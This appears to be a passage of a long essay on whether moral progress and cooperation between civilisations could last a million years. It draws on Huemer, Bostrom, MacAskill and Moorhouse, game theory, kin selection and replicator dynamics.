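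He compares this to progress in science. The Iroquois believed that a muskrat made the continents by piling mud on a turtle's back, while in an ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree about how the Earth formed because there was a truth to find and they had a way of finding it.

A practice doesn't end just because it is unjust, so Huemer also has to explain how moral truth could affect events. He suggests that some people are slightly better than their neighbours at noticing moral errors, although hardly anyone can see far beyond what their own society accepts. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could extend it. Huemer expects reformers to win more often than they lose, because they tend to be less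 biased than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders. If he is right, reformers provide the steady pull towards moral truth that a civilisation would need to improve over thousands of generations.

But clever and influential people have also led their societies in bad directions. In the early twentieth century many scientists and social reformers supported eugenics, including the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit. Huemer can answer that later reformers rejected eugenics, though this took decades. The number of democracies peaked in the year his paper was published, which also weakens his view that democracy was "poised to take over the globe".

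### Other explanations

Huemer's comparison with science works best if societies reached liberal values independently, but many copied others or had little choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that Britain pressed other countries to give up slavery, and that Germany and Japan adopted democracy after losing the Second World War. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, although its president presented the change as a revelation.

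They describe three ways values could have converged without anyone discovering a moral truth. The table compares the implications of these three explanations and Huemer's.

| Why values became more liberal | What to expect when conditions change |
|---|---|
| People discovered moral truths | Progress resumes after setbacks and extends to new issues |
| One wave of influence happened to spread | Values change when powers with different values become dominant |
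| Industrial societies reward liberal values | Values change when the economy rewards something else |
| Societies felt pressure to conform | Values drift apart when societies have less to gain from fitting in |

Different values might easily have spread instead. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and they might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War.

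Huemer objects to the industrial explanation because it would be a great coincidence if modern economies made slavery, torture, war and male-only voting all less useful at about the same time. But a single cause can have many effects. Workers who can read, move to a city and organise are hard to enslave and hard to deny a vote. Huemer also doubts that wealth and security make people liberal, since aristocrats had both and oppressed everyone else. That comparison is weak, because aristocrats got much of their wealth from the people they oppressed. If the industrial explanation is right, any change that makes free workers less useful puts liberal values at risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could be such a change, since human labour might no longer have any economic value.

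The recent retreat of democracy is hard to explain by industrialisation, because many of the countries involved are richer than they have ever been. It fits better with a wave of influence that is weakening. Huemer could fairly call it a temporary setback, though, since twenty years is short compared with the centuries he describes. More than one explanation may be partly right.

Of the four explanations, only moral discovery gives a general reason to expect civilisations that never meet to share liberal values. Industrial conditions would produce those values elsewhere only if alien economies also depended on free and educated workers.

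### Those who cannot speak up

Huemer finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but human conduct has become worse in some ways. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and Forethought reports that they now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year, which is eight or nine per person. If the suffering of these animals matters even a little, it could outweigh much of the progress in how people treat each other.

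Since 1900, people have invented cheaper ways of producing meat that are also crueller to animals, though people themselves probably haven't become crueller. A civilisation's conduct can therefore get much worse while its values stay the same, or even improve, if its power grows faster than its concern for those it affects.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that other changes look like losses from particular moral standpoints. Countries imprison far more people than they used to. Families have also become smaller, which is a loss to a utilitarian who thinks it good to create happy people. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have more than a billion people.

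Many past gains came from groups that spoke up for themselves. Workers went on strike, women marched for the vote and colonised peoples demanded independence. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who don't yet exist or artificial minds designed never to complain. Progress that depended on protest may therefore not reach them.

Reform doesn't always depend on protest by the victims. Many British campaigners against slavery had never been slaves, and in 1822 Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, which can't campaign for themselves. These cases support Huemer's account of reformers and Singer's idea that reasoning widens the circle of concern. But the growth of factory farming since then suggests that reform is much harder when the victims have no power and mistreating them makes food cheaper.

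### Why every observer has a successful past

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) uses "Panglossian view" for the belief that past progress gives us good grounds to expect more. The name comes from Pangloss, the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. The progress Bostrom has in mind ranges from the first living cells to minds, science and longer lives.

Bostrom objects that this success may have been luck. Suppose life begins on a million planets and dies out on 99.9 per cent of them before producing anyone who can think about the past. The other 1,000 would have observers, all of whom would look back on an unbroken record of survival and growing intelligence. They would see the same record if life succeeded on 99.9 per cent of planets instead, so they can't tell from it which kind of universe they live in. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, because we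 can observe only a past that led to observers.

This objection applies much more to the survival of life than to moral change. Historians could easily have lived in a world that still kept slaves, so their existence did not guarantee that they would find slavery had declined. Avoiding nuclear war is closer to Bostrom's example, because a bad enough war in 1962 might have left no historians.

Judgements of moral change are also biased, because people learn their values from the society they grow up in and so are likely to see the past as a gradual approach to their own views. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it trivial that values have moved towards modern ones. Historians in a future slave-owning empire might describe our period as a lapse from which their ancestors recovered. Huemer can partly answer this objection, because even someone who disliked liberal values could see that they are consistent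 with one another and have spread.

Bostrom also argues that a trend can end even if it was never due to luck. Human energy use, for example, has grown for centuries but can't grow at the same rate for many more. He describes futures in which intelligence and complexity keep increasing while everything people value disappears. He argues that past progress is a poor reason to rule this out, though he doesn't claim it will happen.

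### From a few centuries to a million years

Organised campaigns against slavery began about 250 years ago. If the million years were a day, that would be about 22 seconds.

Suppose that moral progress had continued without a break for those 250 years, and that each year carried the same risk that it would end for good. We could then say with 95 per cent confidence that this risk was below about 1.2 per cent a year. But at a risk of 1.2 per cent a year, progress would last only about 84 years on average. To be equally confident that progress had at least an even chance of lasting a million years, we would need an unbroken record of more than four million years.

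These centuries show that a society's values can change enormously within a few generations, without genetic change. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that evolved creatures can never overcome their original hostility to outsiders. It also means that slavery could disappear and return many times in a million years.

We could learn more from a good explanation of the trend than from its length. If reformers in every generation really do understand morality a little better than their neighbours, there is no obvious reason for the process to stop after 250 years or 250,000. But if liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, they may last only as long as those economies do.

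## Cooperation and trade among agents with different goals

A civilisation could also treat others well without having better values, if it benefited from doing so. Most shopkeepers don't cheat their regular customers, and they don't need to be especially virtuous or share their customers' religion to behave this way. If something similar holds between civilisations, they might leave each other in peace for a very long time even if they want completely different things.

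### When self-interest is enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes David Hume's story of two farmers who care nothing for each other. One farmer's corn is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if they harvested the two fields together. But the farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow, so his neighbour does not help him. Both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

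In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two selfish players who meet only once will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

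If they meet again and again, they can punish each other. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Let $\delta$ be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. A player who always cooperates gets $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or $5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$. Cooperating is at least as good if

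$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $3 \geq 5 - 4\delta$, so $\delta \geq \frac{1}{2}$. Each player must value the next round at least half as much as this one. The factor $\delta$ covers both a player's impatience and the chance that the next round never happens. The encyclopedia mentions the lower chance of meeting again in cities as an explanation of why people are more courteous in villages.

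If two civilisations need 100 years to respond to each other, a cheat gains for a century before the other can punish it. If they discount the future by 1 per cent a year, the next round is worth $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37, of this one, and cooperation fails. At 0.1 per cent a year it is worth 0.90, and cooperation holds. The break-even rate is about 0.7 per cent.

Cooperation over greater distances requires more patience. A message across the Galaxy and its reply take at least 200,000 years, so civilisations at opposite ends could cooperate in this way only if they discounted the future by less than about 3.5 parts in a million each year. The risk of extinction alone needn't prevent this. Two civilisations that each had an even chance of lasting a million years would have about a 76 per cent chance of both surviving the 200,000 years. But they would also have to care about the distant future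 almost as much as the present, and selection may or may not make anyone that patient.

Cooperation can also fail when both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, since no punishment can follow. Their choices in the round before therefore can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Very old civilisations might face such a deadline, because the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies out of each other's reach. In practice, people who know the length of a long game still tend to cooperate until the last few rounds. A slight doubt about whether the other player will reason this way can be enough to make cooperation sensible, so the deadline probably matters little while it is far away.

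### How cooperation starts, and how it breaks down

In *The evolution of cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) used a mathematical model and a computer tournament to show that reciprocity can start where nearly everyone cheats, do well against many other strategies and resist invasion once established. Their best-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

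With the payoffs above and $\delta = 0.9$, two players who always defect get 10 points each in total, and two tit-for-tat players get 30 each. Tit for tat gets 9 against a constant defector, because it loses only the first round. If a fraction $p$ of its games are against other tit-for-tat players, it averages $30p + 9(1-p)$, which is more than 10 when $p$ is above 1/21. A few cooperators can therefore do better than the defectors around them even if only 5 per cent of their games are against each other.

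Tit for tat won both of the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran, the second against entrants who had seen the results of the first. But no strategy is best against all opponents, and tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament with similar rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating indefinitely. More forgiving strategies avoid this. Civilisations that could barely see each other would need to be forgiving, since otherwise a misread signal might start a feud that they didn't notice for centuries and took even longer to end.

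### Stable arrangements that nobody likes

Constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. So are many mixtures of cooperation and defection. Game theorists call the results that show this "folk theorems" because they knew them long before anyone published them. According to one version, for any fraction of the rounds, from none to all, there is an equilibrium in which sufficiently patient players cooperate that often. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that different versions of the game have similarly many equilibria.

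Some equilibria are horrible for everyone. In an example from the blog post *Hell is game theory folk theorems*, 100 people share a room, and each repeatedly chooses a temperature between 30 and 100°C. They all feel the average, which hurts but doesn't injure them. By custom everyone chooses 99, and if anybody disobeys, everyone must choose 100 in the next round. If one person chooses 30, the average falls to 98.3. The others then choose 100, and if the rebel stays at 30, the average rises to 99.3, which is worse than the original 99. So nobody rebels, although they would all prefer 30.

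A reply called *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* argues that the original example isn't robust. If two people hold out at 30 together, the average during the punishment is 98.6, which leaves them better off than obeying. But if the customary temperature were 60, with the same punishment, 58 people would have to rebel together to be better off. Moderately bad customs may therefore last longer than terrible ones.

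One reader of the original post objected that real nastiness comes from people who gain by hurting others, and nobody gains in the post's example. That's a fair criticism of the example, but customs that benefit somebody should be even harder to end. Slave owners, for instance, had an incentive to punish anyone who helped a slave escape. A very long peace between civilisations might rest on mutual respect, or on a rule that every newcomer must hand over most of its planets.

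### How rivals became parts of one body

Evolution has produced a great deal of cooperation among creatures that cannot bargain or plan. Part of the explanation is kin selection, in which a gene spreads by making its carrier help relatives who are likely to have the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964:

$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and $r$ is how closely the two are related, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. A gene that makes an animal have one fewer offspring can therefore spread if it gives a full sister more than two extra, or a first cousin more than eight.

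Kin selection can't make separately evolved civilisations kind to each other, because they have no common ancestors and their relatedness, $r$, is zero. But it has helped former rivals combine into much larger cooperative units. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Cooperation*, a teaching script, says that all the major transitions in the evolution of life involved new cooperative structures. In each, something had to stop the parts from competing in ways that would destroy the whole.

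| Former rivals | What they became | What limits conflict between them |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Chromosomes | The cell copies them all together, and each usually has an even chance of reaching an egg or sperm |
| Simple cells | Complex cells | The descendants of swallowed bacteria usually pass down through only one parent, so rival lines rarely meet |
| Single cells | Animal bodies | All the cells descend from one fertilised egg, few can pass on their genes, and the body kills many that multiply out of turn |
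| Solitary insects | Colonies | Workers are close relatives, and honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay |

These arrangements moved competition up a level. A liver cell can't leave descendants in the next generation of animals, so its genes do well only if the whole animal does. Selection then acts mainly between animals, favouring those whose cells work together best. A lion's cells cooperate almost perfectly, which makes the lion very good at killing zebras. Ants live peacefully within their colony but fight wars with neighbouring colonies.

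Human history has some of the same pattern. Villages that once raided each other joined into kingdoms, which then fought larger wars. If a civilisation united its members as closely as the cells of a body, it would probably be safe from civil war, but it might become more dangerous to its neighbours.

Cooperation between the cells of a body can also break down. Cancer, in which cells revert to multiplying independently, causes about one in six human deaths. Most cancers die with their host, but one has survived for thousands of years by passing from dog to dog. Cancer persists partly because it mostly strikes after people have had their children, when natural selection against it is weak. A civilisation would have to restrain its own runaway factions for a million years, and a faction that reached another star might outlive the civilisation, as the dog cancer outlived its first host.

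A further transition could in principle unite civilisations. But the parts of a body are in constant contact, which is impossible over many light years. Competition between bodies also eliminates those that control their cells badly. A union of all civilisations would have no rivals to displace it if cooperation within it broke down, so it would depend entirely on agreements that bound all its members.

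### Do rich civilisations cooperate more?

Vallstrom (2024) argues in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that cooperation should increase as societies become safer and richer. Since extra resources matter less to people who already have plenty, a rich society gives up little by sharing with others in return for help later. Old, cooperative societies that already had plenty might therefore see no reason to colonise whole galaxies.

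Vallstrom uses hunter-gatherers whose luck varies from day to day to illustrate the benefit of sharing. Suppose two women each gather 1 unit of food every day, and one of them, by chance, finds 15 more. Suppose too that each doubling of a person's food adds one point to her well-being, starting from zero at 1 unit. If they don't share, the lucky one gets 4 points and the unlucky one gets none, so each averages 2 points a day over time. If they split the food equally, each gets about 3.1 points every day. Without diminishing returns, sharing wouldn't raise their average.

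The paper also tests the idea with computer simulations. In each round, players first divide a prize in pairs, with one making the other an offer. The program then ranks all the players by how cooperative they are and pairs them for a second game, matching the first player in the upper half with the first in the lower half, the second with the second, and so on. The higher-ranked player in each pair makes the offer. After many rounds, offers settle at around half the prize. They rise above half if a cooperative partner also adds to the proposer's gains, because players then compete to attract good partners.

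The model's result depends heavily on its pairing rule, which gives generous players better partners. The model therefore assumes that others can see who is generous and that generosity brings a reward. These assumptions are reasonable for a band of hunters who know each other well and can choose whom to hunt with, but much less so for civilisations thousands of light years apart, which may have only one neighbour and know little about it.

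It also isn't clear that wealth makes cooperation easier. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where well-being rises with the logarithm of income, diminishing returns make cooperation easier, but getting richer doesn't. To keep cooperating, a player who earns 2 units a round from other sources needs to value the next round only 0.40 times as much as this one, instead of the 0.50 needed without diminishing returns. If she earns 100 units from other sources, the threshold returns to almost 0.50, because the gain from cheating and the punishment both matter less to her. If the stakes grow in proportion to her income, the threshold stays at 0.40 however rich she becomes.

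Vallstrom reports mixed evidence from experiments. Wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people. But when more money is at stake, people tend to offer others a smaller share, and in some experiments they are less reluctant to lie. The stakes in dividing a galaxy would be larger than in any experiment. The argument about colonisation also assumes that nearly everyone's wants would level off, which MacAskill and Moorhouse have given reasons to doubt.

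### Those who cannot hit back

Reciprocity protects only those who can reward or punish. Suppose one player in the repeated game is too weak to retaliate or walk away. The strong player then gets 5 points in every round by exploiting it and 3 by cooperating. Valuing future rounds gives the strong player no reason to cooperate, because the weak player can't punish it for cheating. A strong civilisation with a perfectly rational concern for its distant future would therefore still do better by taking what it wanted from a weak one.

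Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would be obliged to treat them gently, out of humanity, but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. Their safety would depend entirely on our kindness. Farm animals and future generations are in much the same position now, and a young civilisation might be in that position relative to one a million years older.

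Vallstrom accepts that an old society would probably help another old society that asked for help, if helping required little of it. But it would have almost nothing to gain from contacting us, and it wouldn't try to intervene in everything that went wrong in the universe. Vallstrom points out that we probably wouldn't blame old societies for failing to help the Neanderthals.

Fear of retaliation may give weak civilisations some protection from strong ones. A civilisation that is helpless today might be a dangerous enemy in 10,000 years, and might remember how its neighbours treated it. Others who care about it might also punish anyone who harmed it. Even the strongest civilisation in sight can't be sure that nobody stronger is watching. If conquering a planet would increase a civilisation's wealth by a thousandth, but a stronger observer would respond by taking everything it had, a chance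 of more than about 1 in 1,000 that such an observer existed would be enough to deter it.

But the fear of a future enemy can also lead to a first strike, as in Liu Cixin's dark forest.

### Trading between moral views

Agents who disagree about what is good can sometimes make a bargain that each considers an improvement, which is called moral trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop dropping litter, both think the world is better, without either having to persuade the other.

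The possible gains from trade are much larger when people value different parts of the universe. Suppose most of a civilisation wants a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia that fits easily inside one galaxy, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. If they can reach a billion galaxies, the minority gives up only a billionth of what it wanted, and the majority gives up almost nothing it cared about. Groups could also trade because some want their share sooner or are more willing to take risks.

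Groups with different goals can sometimes both benefit from the same resources. The essay describes one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. If they split everything in half, each would get 50 per cent of what it wanted. But if they used everything to create beings who were both very happy and very wise, and each group thought these beings 90 per cent as good as its own ideal, both would get 90 per cent. The essay calls this a "hybrid good".

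Trade works much less well between groups whose wants have no limit. If each group values every extra galaxy as much as the last, it loses as much by giving one up as it gains by getting one, so only a hybrid good, which both groups value, can make both better off. If the groups start with equal shares, each must consider the hybrid more than half as good as its own ideal. This is unlikely if each ideal is very specific, as it was for the two utilitarians who disagreed about the best kind of happiness.

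Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two people who think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may find no act of worship that satisfies both. Either could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist, because the two would want different things from the same planet.

A civilisation that waits a million years to divide up the galaxies might find it harder to agree on how to do so. People who have not yet satisfied their ordinary wants may be content with a small share of the cosmos. Once they are so rich that only their limitless wants remain, they may demand much more.

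People with minority views can also lose the chance to trade. If a few people hold all the power, they may not include anyone who holds a particular view. Under majority rule, most people might ban something they don't care about, even though a minority would have given up a great deal to keep it.

### Threats

The ability to make bargains also makes extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, Alice spends his resources on things he thinks are worthless. Either way, he would rather Alice didn't exist, but he wouldn't feel that way about someone who made him an honest offer.

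Even a few threats, if carried out, could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose a civilisation uses 99 per cent of its resources to create good lives and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good lives does good, the total is $99 - 100 = -1$, which is worse than an empty universe. The ratio is invented, but many people think extreme suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness, and producing suffering may take few resources.

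Refusing to give in makes threats less attractive. If Alice gains 10 units when Bob gives in and loses 1 when she carries out the threat, she gains on average only if he gives in more than one time in eleven. If she knows he will never give in, she has no rational reason to threaten him. But Bob has to keep refusing while the animals suffer, which may be hardest for those who care most about them. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples, even if nobody ever carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that prevented extortion, or that it would last. They say they haven't studied threats in depth and that little public writing on them exists, partly because explaining threats may encourage people to make them.

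They consider how likely trade is to produce a future nearly as good as it could be, depending on which moral view is correct. On some views there is a limit to how much good the universe can contain, while on others there is no limit, so twice as many galaxies can be twice as good.

| If the correct moral view says that | With some threats carried out | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Good has a limit, and can make up for bad fairly easily | Likely | Likely |
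| Good has a limit, and bad counts for much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Good has no limit, and can make up for bad fairly easily | Uncertain | Unlikely unless other views want similar things |
| Good has no limit, and bad counts for much more | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other views want similar things |

These arguments partly led MacAskill to estimate the future's expected value at 5 to 10 per cent. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put it below 1 per cent. He raised it to nearly 10 per cent when he first encountered some of the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it slightly after studying them more closely. The estimate is a personal judgement, not the output of a model, and it averages over very different futures. A 5 to 10 per cent chance of an almost perfect future, with a future worth almost nothing otherwise, would give the same figure.

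### Has somebody already made the rules?

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that powerful civilisations may already have norms that they expect others to follow. He calls whoever has the most influence at the largest scale the "cosmic host", which might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent machines, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks that a host probably exists. If the universe is infinite, for example, it almost certainly contains civilisations far more advanced than ours, even if all of them are too far away for us ever to see. Our failure to detect other civilisations in our own Galaxy is therefore little evidence against a host.

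Bostrom describes several ways the members of a host might come to share norms. They might develop similar values as they advanced. Those that met might work out rules, as countries have done with the Geneva Conventions. Even members at war with each other might want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. He doesn't assume any of this has happened, and allows that the members might be in conflict or have nothing to do with each other.

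He also suggests that civilisations could coordinate without ever meeting, by predicting each other's choices. Suppose you play the prisoner's dilemma once, against a distant stranger who reasons very much like you. Let $q$ be the chance that the stranger makes the same choice as you, whichever you make. You can expect $3q$ points if you cooperate and $q + 5(1-q)$, or $5 - 4q$, if you defect, so cooperating is better if $q$ is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because your choice doesn't cause the stranger's. Civilisations that evolved separately might also reason so differently that $q$ was close to one half, which would make defecting better.

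According to Bostrom, newcomers would have both selfish and moral reasons to follow the host's norms. The host might be able to reward or punish them, now or later. It might also simply be right to respect its wishes, as a guest follows the rules of a house even when they seem odd. And if there are moral truths, beings much more intelligent than us are more likely to have found them. Bostrom is mainly concerned with how humans should design superintelligent machines, which he wants to be modest and cooperative. He suspects that the host would prefer newcomers whose wants are easy to satisfy. Humans seem to be like this, since most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100.

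The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon welcomes the idea for religious reasons in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024). He argues that anything with this role functions as God, whether or not people are willing to call it that.

The most detailed criticism, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, points out that Bostrom's argument depends on several assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, able to coordinate, and interested in what happens far away. Their preferences must also give us a reason to obey, and superintelligent machines must be able to discover those preferences. The essay argues that minds may not all be rational in the same way. Octopuses and dolphins manage well in their own surroundings without anything like human technology, and an alien species might be extremely capable without any concept of morality.

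The essay also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because many parties expect each other to keep to it. If a rule exists only because someone very strong can impose it with almost no effort, the weak may be wise to obey, but they have much less moral reason to. This matters for Bostrom's comparison with a guest, because a guest can usually leave. Distance also makes norms harder to maintain. When messages take thousands of years, most dealings happen only once, and a civilisation can check its neighbour's conduct at the border but not deep inside its territory. Some civilisations, such as those sleeping until the universe cools, might take no part in making the norms and might disagree with them when they wake.

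The essay proposes some norms that very different civilisations might share: keeping their beliefs accurate, giving some weight to every being whose welfare matters, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating with others who reason similarly, and avoiding irreversible steps. Self-interest could support several of these, since almost anyone benefits from accurate beliefs and from keeping options open. It is harder to see why self-interest would lead a powerful civilisation to care about beings that can do nothing for it.

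## What selection favours over long periods

A civilisation that helps those who can do nothing in return uses resources that a less generous rival would have free for growth. This may make no visible difference over a century, but over a million years even a tiny disadvantage could in principle leave the generous civilisation with almost nothing. Most pessimism about the long run comes from this argument, which relies on simple mathematics and on conditions that people often leave unstated.

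### The mathematics of a small advantage

Selection occurs only when types differ, successors resemble the types they came from, and the differences affect how many successors each type leaves. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) defines a replicator as an object that can reproduce itself with "hereditary stability".

The standard description of selection is the replicator equation:

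$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $x_i$ is type $i$'s share of the total, $f_i$ is its growth rate (its "fitness") and $\bar{f}$ is the average growth rate of all the types, weighted by their shares. A type's share rises if the type grows faster than the average and falls if it grows more slowly. If a type grows by 3 per cent a year and the average is 4 per cent, its share shrinks.

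If there are only two types, and one always grows faster by the same amount $s$, its share $x$ changes at the rate $sx(1-x)$. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) points out that the faster type eventually dominates as long as some of it exists at the start. The ratio of the faster type to the slower one grows by a factor of $e^{st}$ in $t$ years.

Suppose one type grows by 1.01 per cent a year and the other by 1 per cent. After 10,000 years, the ratio of the first to the second has grown by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, so two types that started out equal have 73 and 27 per cent of the total. After a million years the factor is $e^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{43}$. The faster type would have caught up even if it had started with a gram of matter and the slower one with the mass of 13 billion Suns.

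According to *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019), the growth rates have to be established separately. Anyone who claims that selection will gradually eliminate kindness or joy therefore needs evidence that they slow growth.

### When a small advantage stops mattering

Successors also have to keep the trait. Suppose a type has the same advantage of 0.01 percentage points a year, but each year one in 20,000 of its members switches to the rival type and nobody switches back. Its share eventually settles at one half. If more than one in 10,000 switches each year, the type dies out despite its advantage. Human customs change much faster than this, so such a small advantage would hardly affect them, though it could matter a great deal for beings that copied themselves exactly.

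The factor of $e^{100}$ also assumes that the gap never closes, although exponential growth has to end long before a million years are up. Suppose the gap starts at a full percentage point a year and halves every century. The ratio between the types then shifts by a factor of only 4.2 over all future time, and a minority of 1 per cent grows to about 4 per cent. Small advantages also matter less when civilisations expand into empty space. If two civilisations spread from distant starting points and one is 1 per cent faster, the faster one always occupies about 3 per cent more volume, whether they have been spreading for a thousand years or a million.

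But shares can keep shifting after the total stops growing. *On the asymptotic behavior of the solutions to the replicator equation* (2009) notes that the equation stays the same if every type's growth rate changes by the same amount, provided that amount depends only on the total population. Overcrowding on an island, for example, might reduce every type's growth rate equally. A type that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year then gradually replaces one that would otherwise grow by 1 per cent.

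Replacement therefore depends on whether places and property change hands. People die, firms go bankrupt and armies seize land, so selection can continue in a world with no growth. It would stop if the owners were immortal and never sold, lost or gave away anything. It would also stop if one type replaced all the others, at least until new variants appeared.

The types that selection favours needn't be better off than the population they replace. Selection raises the average growth rate when each type's rate is fixed, but a type's success often depends on which other types are present. For example, players of the previous section's prisoner's dilemma might meet at random for single rounds and leave successors in proportion to their points. If a fraction $x$ of them cooperate, cooperators average $3x$ points and defectors average $1 + 4x$. Defectors always do better, so they take over, and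 the average score falls from nearly 3, when almost everyone cooperates, to 1, when everyone defects.

### Farming as a change that few would have chosen

Something like this may have happened when farming replaced hunting and gathering. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses farming as a historical example of how competition can push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi calls a future that goes this way an evolutionary future.

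Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers, but they could get more food from the same land, so they could live in larger groups. If a valley could feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers would usually win a fight over it. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. A band that foresaw all this happening could have refused to farm, but it would probably have lost its land to people who farmed.

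Assadi presents this only as a plausible reading of the evidence. Some people may have started farming because their environment was getting worse, as Denning mentioned, but competition could still explain why so few went back. Farming eventually made cities, science and modern medicine possible, so many people today may be glad of a change that its first generations would have rejected. Assadi's definition allows for this, because an evolutionary future can be good or bad as long as competition brought it about and those who had power beforehand would not have chosen it. Ordinary business competition doesn't count if people set it up on purpose, because then they have chosen it.

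Competition could shape the distant future in two ways. If technology eventually stops changing, whatever practices are most competitive at that point might stay dominant indefinitely. Competition might also change what people want, so that a civilisation that gained control over its future after 100,000 years of competition would choose according to the values competition had left it with.

### Bostrom's outsourcers and joyless workers

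Bostrom describes two futures in which competition removes what people value even as technology keeps advancing. Both involve uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain in detail and run a copy of the mind on a computer.

In the first future, an upload finds that she can do her accounts more cheaply by hiring a specialised arithmetic program than by keeping the ability herself. Later she hires a program to put her thoughts into words, and another to examine her goals and make her decisions. Some uploads prefer to do everything themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. In the end there may be no people left, only programs that buy and sell each other's services. If none of these programs or their combinations is conscious, this society could be richer and cleverer than ours without benefiting anyone.

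Bostrom considers whether a whole mind might be the most efficient unit. A language program might work well only with an arithmetic program made to fit it, so a bundle of abilities roughly like a human's could do better than a collection of separate parts. Similarly, firms keep some work in-house because finding, instructing and checking a contractor takes effort. But he sees no strong reason to expect human-like minds to survive for this reason. Their design may be best only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data.

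In the second future, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive and intense work. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and have children, and people now enjoy them for their own sake. If these activities stopped being useful, those who gave them up would do better than those who didn't.

People have always competed and still find time to dance. Bostrom argues that this doesn't show they always will, because modern humans are out of evolutionary balance, having evolved in conditions that no longer exist. Someone whose only aim was to have as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks as often as they could. Few people want to do this, because evolution gave our ancestors a desire for sex and an attachment to children, which were enough to ensure reproduction before contraception. If technology and society stayed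 as they are for long enough, selection would probably favour a direct desire for descendants, or an aversion to birth control.

Culture could bring this about faster than genes. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious sect in North America whose women had nine children each on average, according to a 1953 study. If all the children survived, stayed in the sect and did the same, 10,000 people would have about 7.6 billion descendants after nine generations. Hutterite families have become much smaller since the study, which shows how much the forecast depends on successors keeping the trait.

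Uploads would have fewer obstacles to rapid population growth. A copy would start as an adult with the same desires as the original. If one upload's copies doubled in number every week, they would outnumber today's humans within eight months, given enough computers to run them. No economy could grow that fast, so income per head would fall until most uploads couldn't afford to make more copies.

### Showing off, and two ways to lose

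Much of what people value may have evolved as a way of showing off. A peacock with a heavy tail proves that he is healthy enough to carry it, and a man who writes witty poems may be proving that his brain works well. Advanced beings would presumably still need to prove their strengths to partners and rivals, so one might hope that art and play would survive.

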